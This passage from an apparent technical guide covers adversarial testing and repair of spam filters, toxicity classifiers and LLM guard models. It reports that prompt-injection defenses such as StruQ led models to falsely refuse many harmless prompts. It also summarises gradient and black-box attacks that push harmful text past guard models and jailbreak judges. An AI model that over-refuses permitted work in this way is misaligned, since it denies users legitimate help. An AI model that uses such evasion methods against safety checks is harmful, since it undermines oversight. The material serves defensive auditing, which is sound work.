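To compare attack with defense, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker would need for a 2 percent success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope m means

A = C × Dᵐ

where D is the training compute, A is the attack compute and C is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling the training compute would force the attacker to double the attack compute. With a slope below 1, the attacker can keep the same success rate with a smaller increase. If m were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. If the attacker also spent 100 times as much, the success rate would rise above 2 percent.

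The slope was below 1 for every model size studied. It describes how attack compute and training compute grow relative to each other, so it doesn't mean an attack takes less compute than the training. An attacker who optimizes each message separately also spends compute on every message, while the developer spends it on training once.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger, because the same amount of training compute forced the attacker to use more compute. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from the Pythia spam filters. The trend was also less favorable to the developer when the attacker used a method or position that the training hadn't covered.

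Howe and colleagues also measured how well the training carried over to other attacks. Training against the greedy coordinate gradient search protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker black-box attack. Training on random tokens did much less against the gradient search, whose success rate fell from above 95 percent to below 75 percent for small models. Larger models improved less.

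The position of the added tokens mattered too. After training on tokens at the end of messages, larger models also resisted tokens inserted 90 percent of the way through, while some smaller models stopped improving. This training did not reliably protect models against tokens at the start. That test used only one training run because it required a lot of compute, but the result was similar across model sizes. Developers of spam filters should therefore vary the position of the added tokens during training.

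### Switching off attention heads

An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between positions in a transformer. The standard BERT model has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for heads that make toxicity classifiers vulnerable to attack. They studied BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

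Their attack follows the gradient through embedding space, within a fixed distance of the original embeddings, and uses a second BERT model to suggest replacement words. They then set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measured the loss on the attacked text. If the loss fell, they considered the head vulnerable. They chose heads using half of the successful attacks and tested them on the other half.

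They compared this repair with the fast gradient method (FGM), a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. FGM computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embeddings, moves them a small fixed distance ε along it by adding εg/‖g‖, and trains on the result, without searching for tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked text. Without repair, the classifiers got at most 0.16 percent of the held-out half right, because it contained only successful attacks.

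| Classifier and data | One head off | Five heads off | FGM, best epoch | FGM, later epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.9 | 84.7 | 42.7 | 6–20 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 71.6 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 12–32 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.1 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 31–34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 24.0 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 38 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. On Jigsaw, models trained with FGM lost most of their accuracy on attacked text in the epoch after their best one. BERT's fell from 42.7 percent after the third epoch to 10.9 percent after the fourth, and RoBERTa's fell from 69.0 percent after the first to 12.4 percent after the second. Developers couldn't have detected this from the training loss, which kept falling, or from accuracy on unaltered comments, which dropped by only 0.3 points for BERT and 1.4 for RoBERTa. A developer using FGM should therefore attack the copy of the model saved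 after every epoch.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that one dominant head in each Jigsaw model caused the collapse. In their explanation, FGM's changes to the embeddings mostly reflect that head's gradients, and the training makes the model rely on that head even more. FGM was much more stable on ToxiGen, where the vulnerability was spread over more heads.

Head suppression looks very effective on Jigsaw, but the results depend heavily on how many of the comments are toxic. When 10 percent were toxic, switching off BERT's two most vulnerable heads raised accuracy on attacked comments by 66.5 points. When 90 percent were toxic, the gain was only 7.3 points. Let t be the gain on toxic comments and n the gain on harmless ones. Then

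0.1t + 0.9n = 66.5 and 0.9t + 0.1n = 7.3.

Solving for the two gains gives about 74 points on harmless comments and almost exactly zero on toxic ones. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives about 97 points and zero. These values also predict the results for the intermediate shares of toxic comments to within about half a point. The repair corrected the models' errors on harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but not their errors on abuse that the attack had disguised.

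The repair also made the classifiers miss more ordinary abuse. On unaltered Jigsaw comments, BERT lost 0.9 points of accuracy when 10 percent of the comments were toxic and 18.6 points when 90 percent were. RoBERTa lost 1.7 and 36.9 points. These losses imply that BERT missed about 21 percentage points more of the toxic comments than before, and RoBERTa about 41. Raising the threshold for flagging a comment might produce a similar trade between missed abuse and false alarms, so a developer should try that before changing the network.

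The ToxiGen results are smaller but more encouraging. Suppressing two heads helped with both toxic and harmless statements, and performance on unaltered text never fell by more than 2.4 points.

In Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, switching off one of the 1,024 heads raised accuracy on successful attacks from 3.3 to 40.6 percent, and switching off five raised it to 43.5 percent. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off each head in turn on 500 unaltered ToxiGen statements, and none of the ten most vulnerable heads was among the ten that mattered most there. Switching off one of these vulnerable heads therefore probably reduces overall accuracy only slightly, but the paper doesn't report how much accuracy falls when several are switched off together.

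A developer also may not be able to reuse the list of vulnerable heads. An earlier version of the paper identified different heads in BERT, in the first two layers, and reported improvements of only 8 to 9 percent from suppressing them. The developer would have to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

### Training on random token splits

A tokenizer can often divide the same text in several ways. It might normally treat "revolution" as one token, although its vocabulary also contains "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". A model that has seen only the normal division may fail on the others. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by dividing the training text at random.

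Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94 percent on text split into tokens the usual way, but 6.1 percent when an attack searched for the most damaging split. Fine-tuning with the most effective form of random splitting raised accuracy under attack to 69.6 percent. Accuracy on normally split text stayed between 93.8 and 96.2 percent, depending on how many extra splits the training used.

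An older method of dividing words at random repeatedly splits one token into two, so it can't divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. It also produces some divisions more often than others. Steger and colleagues instead sampled evenly from all divisions with a given number of extra pieces, which gave better protection against the attack.

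The operator can keep the normal tokenizer when the model is in use, so the method adds computation only during training. The experiment used 10 random divisions of each of 10,000 training examples. Each split adds a token, so a text with as many splits as original tokens becomes twice as long. The computation needed to sample evenly across a whole text can grow with the square of its length, so an email ten times as long could need up to 100 times as much. Sampling within each token separately takes less computation.

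For most spam filters, this repair addresses a minor risk, because the mail service's tokenizer divides each message into tokens. The risk is greater where outsiders can submit tokens directly. Random division might also help with misspelled words, which tokenizers often break into fragments, but the attacks in the experiments changed only how the text was divided, not the text itself. The experiments also used questions about letters within words, where fragments are unusually informative, so the benefit for detecting spam or abuse could be quite different.

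### Repairs that teach new shortcuts

Repairs can fail in the same way as the original training. If nearly every attack in the new training data contains certain words, the model can reduce its loss by rejecting any text with those words, without learning what makes the text an attack. Li and colleagues found signs of this in defenses against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each of five guard models rejected. Trigger words are words common in attacks.

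| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues report that trigger words raised false refusals by up to 50 percent, but this figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which use different prompts. Only the last two columns show the effect of the words themselves. Removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's rejection rate by about 11 points, so most of its 49-point gap had other causes. The effect is much clearer for ProtectAIv2, whose rate dropped by 30 points. Only 113 prompts had trigger words, so Deepset's drop of 0.9 points amounts to a single prompt.

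A model can also learn where attacks usually appear. StruQ, one of the defenses in the study, retrains the language model itself to resist injected instructions. After this training, Llama 3 refused 6 percent of harmless general-knowledge questions when they came first in a prompt and 90 percent when they came second. Before the training, it refused 0.5 percent and 4 percent, respectively.

The study also reports large losses of accuracy on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and attributes them to unfamiliar topics. The question's position seems to explain most of the loss in the StruQ model. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 68 to 60 percent when the question came first, but from 62 to 5 percent when it came second. A developer who saw only the average might add training data on more topics and leave the problem with position unfixed.

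Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that defense training can also make a model miss more attacks. They tested tool-using language models on 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts that contained security vocabulary. The original Llama 3 model refused 82.7 percent of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. After training with the StruQ defense, it refused 37.4 percent of the attacks and 70.5 percent of the harmless texts. After training with SecAlign, another defense, it refused 26.7 percent of the attacks and 24.6 percent of the harmless texts.

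These drops probably exaggerate the usual effect of the training. Li and Zhao designed the test set to include attacks that the original model refuses and the trained model carries out, so some decline was inevitable. The rise in refusals of harmless text is harder to dismiss. A third defense, Meta SecAlign, reduced detection much less on a related base model, from 79.6 to 68.0 percent, and did not increase false refusals. But it caught 97.2 percent of attempts to remove the model's restrictions, which contain typical attack wording, and only 46.6 percent of direct harmful requests. That gap suggests it too had learned the wording of attacks better than their purpose.

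### Retesting the repaired model

Running the old attacks again is the easiest retest, but it can greatly overestimate the improvement. In the constructed example, a gradient search got 392 of 980 blocked spam messages past the filter, or 40 percent. Suppose only 12 of those 392 edited messages still get through after a repair. The repaired filter blocks 970 of the original 1,000 messages, and a new search gets 291 of those 970 through, or 30 percent. The repair has lowered the attack success rate by 10 percentage points, although 97 percent of the old attacks now fail.

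Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested their repaired classifiers on text that they had altered to mislead the original ones, and they report no new search against the repaired models. Their results on Llama Guard 2 suggest that this could matter a great deal. ToxiGen statements altered to mislead BERT or RoBERTa also misled Llama Guard 2 in 8 to 15 percent of cases, while a search run directly against it succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 statements, or 80 percent. The direct figure may be too high, because the model was only about 69 percent accurate on unaltered statements. Unless it had classified all 2,000 correctly before they were altered, the total includes some of its ordinary errors. Even so, the reused attacks greatly understated how often a new search could succeed.

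A more reliable retest has five steps:

1. Set the repaired model's threshold so that its overall false positive rate matches the original model's.
2. Run a new search against the repaired weights, on messages that played no part in the repair. Search toward both labels and use at least the original budget.
3. Repeat the search from several random starting strings, and repeat the retraining with several random seeds.
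4. Test families of tokens, and positions in the message, that the repair didn't cover.
5. Compare accuracy on unaltered messages within each subgroup and correct label.

The new search should include a black-box attack, since a repair can mask the gradient without making the model more robust. The developer should also retrain the model several times, because a single copy may be unusually robust or fragile by chance. If attacks on three retrained copies succeed 22, 30 and 41 percent of the time, the developer should report all three rates and retest whichever copy it plans to release.

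Held-out families show whether the repair went beyond the words in the new training data. For the "parish" fault, the developer might train on examples with "parish" and "vicar" but keep "chapel" and "deacon" for the retest. If the first two words no longer change verdicts but the other two do, the model has learned the patched words and still treats church vocabulary as a sign of legitimate mail. The developer should choose the held-out families before the repair, because afterward it's tempting to pick words the repaired model already handles correctly.

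The subgroup comparison can show that a repair made the filter worse for one kind of message even if the overall error rate didn't change. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 legitimate messages, 200 of them parish newsletters. Before the repair, the filter blocks 100 messages, including 2 newsletters. Afterward it still blocks 100, but 20 are newsletters. The overall false positive rate is 1 percent both times, while the rate for newsletters has risen from 1 to 10 percent. The contrasting spam may have led the filter to associate "parish" with spam. If the test set had only 20 newsletters, there would be a 12 percent chance that none were blocked even at the higher rate, so small groups need extra test messages.

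For a toxicity classifier, the subgroups should include the groups of people that comments mention. In the earlier version of their paper, Furniturewala and Zubiaga reported that suppressing the most vulnerable head improved accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements by 51 percent for statements about women but by 30 percent for statements about Muslims. They chose the best head separately for each group, so using a single repair for all groups could widen the gap.

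If the retest finds new failures, the developer can add them to the training data and repeat the repair. The words and messages from those failures can then no longer serve as held-out tests, so the developer needs to keep other families and messages in reserve for the next round.

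## Auditing a classifier before release

Even after several rounds of repair, a new search will usually find some messages that get past the filter. The developer must then decide whether the remaining failures are serious enough to hold back the release. In an audit, the developer compares the test results with limits chosen beforehand and records the decision so others can check it.

### OpenAI's checks on its moderation model

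OpenAI's paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how the company checked an early model behind its moderation service. The model gives each text separate scores for eight categories, including hate, self-harm and extremely graphic violence.

To find words the model relied on too heavily, they ran input reduction on the training data, removing tokens until the score fell below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9. They compared the remaining key tokens with third-party services and keyword lists, and estimated that about 97 percent were unsafe.

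They reviewed the other 3 percent by hand. Punctuation marks such as periods had contributed to some scores. Some fragments were long and close to the original text, which suggested that the model had memorized training examples. The model also handled misspellings and spaced-out words poorly.

The model sometimes classified the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were labeled "undesired" and 4 "safe", and Markov and colleagues think this imbalance may be the cause. If the two labels were equally common, a neutral phrase would skew at least this far toward "undesired" about 0.4 percent of the time. The skew has a z score of 2.8, so a significance test across a whole vocabulary would not have flagged it.

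The 97 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. If the third-party services shared the model's shortcuts, such as the reliance on group names described earlier, they would have confirmed a spurious token as unsafe. An insult also counts as a correct key token even when the full text quotes it to comment on it, a use that OpenAI's policy allows.

Before releasing each new version, OpenAI also had people look for failures by hand, a practice known as red-teaming. They found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many hateful training examples came from academic collections of tweets. The model also gave high scores for hate and violence to texts with words such as "black". It should flag "I hate black people" but not "I hate black cats".

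To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling in a group of people made the sentence hateful, while an object, such as a black blanket, made it harmless. The table shows average precision on OpenAI's traffic. Average precision is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, averaged over the full range of thresholds, so a perfect classifier would score 1.

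| Training data | Hate, standard training | Hate, domain adversarial training | Graphic violence, standard training | Graphic violence, domain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.165 | 0.453 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.093 | 0.507 |
| Plus 60,000 examples from OpenAI's traffic | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

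With standard training, the synthetic examples raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. A developer who checked only the category they were trying to improve would have missed that drop. The drop may be due to chance, though, because only about 14 of the roughly 5,500 validation texts would have contained graphic violence if they were a random sample of OpenAI's traffic.

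In domain adversarial training, a second network learns to tell public texts from OpenAI's traffic, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. Despite its name, the method doesn't involve attacks on the classifier. With this method, the synthetic examples had the opposite effect, slightly lowering the score for hate and raising the score for graphic violence. Labeled examples from real traffic improved all four scores.

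In the template examples Markov and colleagues give, every sentence about a group is hateful and every sentence about an object is harmless, so the group's name still predicts the label. Breaking that link would require harmless sentences about the same groups. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bias remained, and that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

Markov and colleagues report token removal and human testing, but no gradient attack. Their input reduction could find only words that raise a score, because it removed tokens from texts that already scored highly. A gradient search could also have looked for words that lower the score of abusive text. It would have ranked the whole vocabulary and might well have found "#" before the human testers did. It would also have given OpenAI an attack success rate to compare across versions. OpenAI would still have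 needed human testers to recognize, for example, that hating cats isn't hate speech.

### White-box tests of guard models

In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report F1 scores on many public benchmarks for the guard models they developed at Qwen, but no white-box test. They warn that attackers may get past the models by paraphrasing or disguising a request, and that targeted attacks may reduce performance.

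Qwen3Guard's benchmark averages also need careful reading. The classifier can label a text "controversial", and the operator chooses whether to treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest model's average F1 score of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator has to choose one mode for all traffic. The model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen.

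Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent spurious associations by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form. For example, they paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger. This pair doesn't separate the word "bomb" from the unsafe label, and another part of their method deliberately generated prompts about explosives that contained that word. Harmless questions about bombs, such as how bomb disposal works, would provide the missing contrast. That gap may help explain why Qwen3Guard blocked more than half of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the tests described earlier.

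ServiceNow trained another guard model on texts with typos, numbers substituted for letters, and paraphrases. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports tests on public benchmarks and on a private set of attacks against AI agents. Training on noisy text may well help with ordinary misspellings, but measuring resistance to optimized tokens requires searching for such tokens against the trained model.

Outside researchers can run a gradient-based attack on a classifier when its developer publishes the weights. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier that researchers use to decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. Gao kept each harmful response unchanged and added 20 tokens, using 50 rounds of greedy coordinate gradient search with 32 candidates per round. The attack changed 21 of 30 verdicts, or 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 86 percent.

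Simpler tests had made the same classifier look robust. Gao put harmless framing around the responses, such as a refusal or a claim that the text was educational. At least one of four framings changed the verdict in only 3.4 percent of cases. A search through a fixed library of framings changed 1 verdict in 15.

Gao considers 70 percent a lower bound because the search used only 1,600 candidate runs per response. But the success rate leveled off before the last round, and the nine remaining responses still had a harmful probability of at least 0.93. New starting strings might therefore help more than extra rounds. Gao reports no random baseline.

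Furniturewala and Zubiaga had similar success with gradient attacks on other open guard models, as did Shi and colleagues. An operator choosing a guard model should look for outside tests like these as well as the developer's own report.

Attack results for one model are a poor guide to how another will perform. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared five guard models on harmful texts that all five had caught before the attack, which makes the comparison fairer. The average attack success rate was 19.8 percent for WildGuard and over 90 percent for a 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian.

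### Ranking findings by harm

A long audit may turn up hundreds of failures, and the ones with the highest attack success rates aren't necessarily the most harmful. For a token that occurs in n messages a day, the number of extra errors is

extra errors per day = n × (q₁ − q₀)

where q₀ is the error rate without the token's influence and q₁ is the rate with it. In a constructed case, an ordinary word occurs in 200,000 harmless messages a day and raises wrongful blocking from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. That makes 200,000 × 0.014 = 2,800 extra errors every day, from a word that changes fewer than one verdict in 70.

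The tester should measure q₀ with the neutral-word swaps described earlier, because messages that contain the word may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Some errors do more damage than others, so the number of errors isn't enough to rank findings. The next table adds two more constructed findings and weights each kind of error, with 1 point for a wrongly blocked message, 0.1 for a delivered spam message, and 100 for a delivered threat.

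| Finding | Messages per day | Error rate without and with the token | Extra errors per day | Points per error | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word gets harmless mail blocked | 200,000 | 0.1%, 1.5% | 2,800 | 1 | 2,800 |
| Odd string gets spam through | 50,000 | 2%, 40% | 19,000 | 0.1 | 1,900 |
| Place name gets threats through | 100 | 10%, 60% | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

The odd string causes by far the most errors but the least harm. The figure of 50,000 messages is a guess about how many spammers would adopt the string, because nobody writes it by accident. If they used it in 10,000 messages, the harm would fall to 380 points. People already use the ordinary word in normal messages, so the developer can count its occurrences in current mail.

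The weights are a matter of judgment, and changing them can change the order. If a delivered threat counted as 50 points, the place name would cause 2,500 points of harm and drop below the ordinary word. The developer should try several reasonable sets of weights and first repair the findings that stay near the top under all of them.

Unless an audit weights errors by severity, rare but serious content will nearly always rank last. In a sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017 percent of prompts, or 170 in a million. Even a trigger that hid all 170 from the classifier would cause fewer errors than a rise of 0.1 percentage points in wrongful blocking, which would affect about 1,000 of the other prompts.

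The ranking should also reflect whom the errors affect. Suppose the 200,000 messages come from 40,000 people who each send five a day, and the word is the name of their town. If errors occur independently, about 90 percent of these people would have at least one message blocked in a 30-day month at the higher error rate, compared with 14 percent at the lower rate. If the same number of errors were spread over millions of users, each user would notice them much less.

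Attack success can also vary with the seriousness of the content. *Poly-Guard* found that guard models held up better under attack on high-severity risks than on low-severity ones, in tests based on the EU's AI Act. But *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial image moderation, found that self-harm content was especially vulnerable to simple changes. A developer can't count on serious content being better protected, so each serious category needs its own attack success rate.

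### A release rule set in advance

A developer who has already seen the results can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing number. A rule written before the tests makes that harder. Sadhu and colleagues, for example, had set a target beforehand, so they had to report that their probe narrowly missed it.

A constructed rule for a mail filter might require all of the following at the threshold planned for release:

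- The filter blocks at most 0.2 percent of harmless messages overall, and at most 0.5 percent in any subgroup.
- A gradient search with 1,280 runs from each of five starting strings gets at most 10 percent of threats past the filter.
- No unrepaired finding causes more than 1,000 points of harm per day.
- Accuracy in each category is no more than two percentage points below that of the model in service.

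The limits should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. If the search gets 16 of 200 threats through, the rate is 8 percent, but the 95 percent interval extends to about 13 percent and the filter fails. If it gets 80 of 1,000 through, the rate is the same, but the interval ends just below 10 percent and the filter passes. Using the upper end gives the developer a reason to collect enough examples of rare categories, and it prevents a filter from passing because the test was too small to detect a problem.

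All three findings in the harm table exceed 1,000 points, so the developer would have to repair them before release. A stricter rule that allowed no successful attacks would be useless, since some attacks still succeed even after extensive adversarial training. The developer also has to compare the new filter with the old one. If attacks get 12 percent of threats past the new filter and 40 percent past the old one, keeping the old one would leave users worse off.

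The release rule should also set out the options after a failed test. The developer might repair the filter, send uncertain messages to human reviewers, or release the filter as a temporary improvement with a date for the next audit. Someone who didn't train the filter should approve any exception and write down the reason.

### Records and regression tests

Another tester should be able to repeat the audit from the record. It needs to include:

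- the exact weights, tokenizer, text-cleaning steps, threshold and policy;
- the test messages and where they came from;
- the search's loss, budget, random seeds, starting strings and excluded words;
- every result, including failed searches and the random baseline;
- the reviewers' labels, the harm weights, and the release decision with the name of the person who made it.

For a model such as Qwen3Guard, the record should also give the choice of strict or loose mode.

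The working triggers belong in a restricted part of the record, while the method and the rates can go in the public report. Gao published the test code and overall results but left out the harmful text, which the code downloads from the original benchmark. For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't share the test set drawn from its own traffic, so it released a separate set of labeled public texts. Outsiders can use that set to test other classifiers, but they can't reproduce the results on OpenAI's traffic.

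A regression test checks whether a repaired fault has come back. For the early OpenAI model, one test could insert "#" into several hundred harmless posts and a neutral symbol into copies of them. The filter would fail the test if it blocked noticeably more of the posts with "#". Another test could use pairs such as "black people" and "black cats" in hateful and harmless sentences. These tests take little computing time, so the developer can run them on every new version, but they don't replace the fresh search in the retest.

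The tests should record scores as well as verdicts. A harmless newsletter might have a logit of −3.0 in one version of the filter, −1.6 in the second and −0.2 in the third. The filter blocks anything above 0, so the newsletter passes each time, but the next retrained version could easily block it. A limit on how far the score may move between versions would reveal the drift at the second version.

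Regression-test messages should stay out of the training data because a model can memorize them, as OpenAI's model seems to have memorized some of its training examples.

Guard models that generate text also need an automated check that every output is one of the permitted verdicts. Young found that two of these models, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes answered a request with harmful content instead of classifying the request. OpenAI's early model didn't have this problem because it could produce only scores.

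### When to repeat the audit

The developer should run a new search after retraining the model or changing the tokenizer or text cleaning, since any of these can alter which tokens matter. If the policy changes, the developer also needs new labels, because a verdict that was correct under the old policy may be wrong under the new one. If only the threshold changes, the developer may be able to reuse saved scores, provided the earlier searches didn't stop as soon as a verdict changed.

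A fault can become more harmful even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the ordinary word in the harm table is the name of a town that normally appears in 2,000 harmless messages a day, and the fault causes 28 extra errors a day. If a flood puts the town in the news and that number of messages rises to 200,000, the same fault causes 2,800. The developer can recalculate the ranking from word counts every week without running another attack.

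The kind of text a classifier receives can also change. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the language model. Developers should therefore regularly draw new test messages from current traffic. A sudden rise in appeals or user complaints is also a good reason to test early.

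### Auditing without the weights

Outside auditors usually can't compute gradients for a commercial service, but they can measure how edits change its verdicts. Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They first submitted each image unaltered and kept only those the service flagged as unsafe. They then tried seven simple changes, such as blurring the image or adding noise, and counted how often the verdict became "safe".

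On a sample of 1,000 pornographic images, inverting the colors got 44.0 percent of flagged images past Amazon's service, 8.1 percent past OpenAI's and 6.3 percent past Google's. Converting them to grayscale got 1.8, 4.2 and 1.1 percent past, respectively. The comparison depends partly on how Alecci and colleagues defined "unsafe", because they counted any label from Amazon but only ratings of "likely" or higher from Google.

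When the strength of a change could be adjusted, they used the strongest version of each image that stayed above a chosen level of similarity to the original. A weaker version might sometimes have succeeded where the strongest one failed. An attacker could try every version and keep any that worked, so the measured success rates may be too low.

Auditors can use the same design for text. They can swap the names of groups, misspell words, or move a suspect phrase within a message. With enough queries, they can check a whole vocabulary for single influential words. *Lost in Moderation* used five million queries, enough to insert each of 50,000 tokens into 100 harmless sentences. Testing every ordered pair of tokens in one sentence would take 2.5 billion queries, which is why a gradient is useful for finding combinations.

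The service's output limits how much an auditor can learn. OpenAI's service returns a confidence score for each category, so an auditor can see that a token affects a score even if the verdict stays the same. Google's service returns a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which hides smaller changes. The provider may also update its model during the audit. Sending the same unaltered messages at the start and end would help reveal this.

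An auditor needs to test many messages to detect a small increase in wrongful blocking. If a service blocks 1.5 percent of harmless messages that contain a certain word, an auditor who tests 200 of them has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors. With 1,000 messages, the auditor would expect about 15 errors, compared with one at the normal rate of 0.1 percent.

Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists, but with them an auditor can't trace it to the training data or run the strongest search for others. As a compromise, the auditor can write the search code and choose the test messages, while the developer runs the code on its own computers and shares the success rates but not the weights. The auditor would still need to confirm that the developer tested the model customers use, for example by comparing the tested model's scores on a set of messages with those from the public service.

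### Legal duties to test

In the European Union, the legal duty depends on how an organization uses the classifier. The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to include measures against adversarial examples. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but doesn't name spam filtering or content moderation. A classifier could still count as high-risk if, for example, an employer used it to evaluate workers' behavior from their messages.

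The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. This duty applies to the general-purpose model itself, so a guard model would normally be relevant only as one of that model's safeguards.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 deals with content moderation more directly. Online services above a certain size must report yearly on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks from their moderation systems and pay for a yearly independent audit. Neither law requires a gradient search. A platform could apparently meet the reporting duty with an error rate measured only on ordinary posts, which would leave out the failures that an attack finds.
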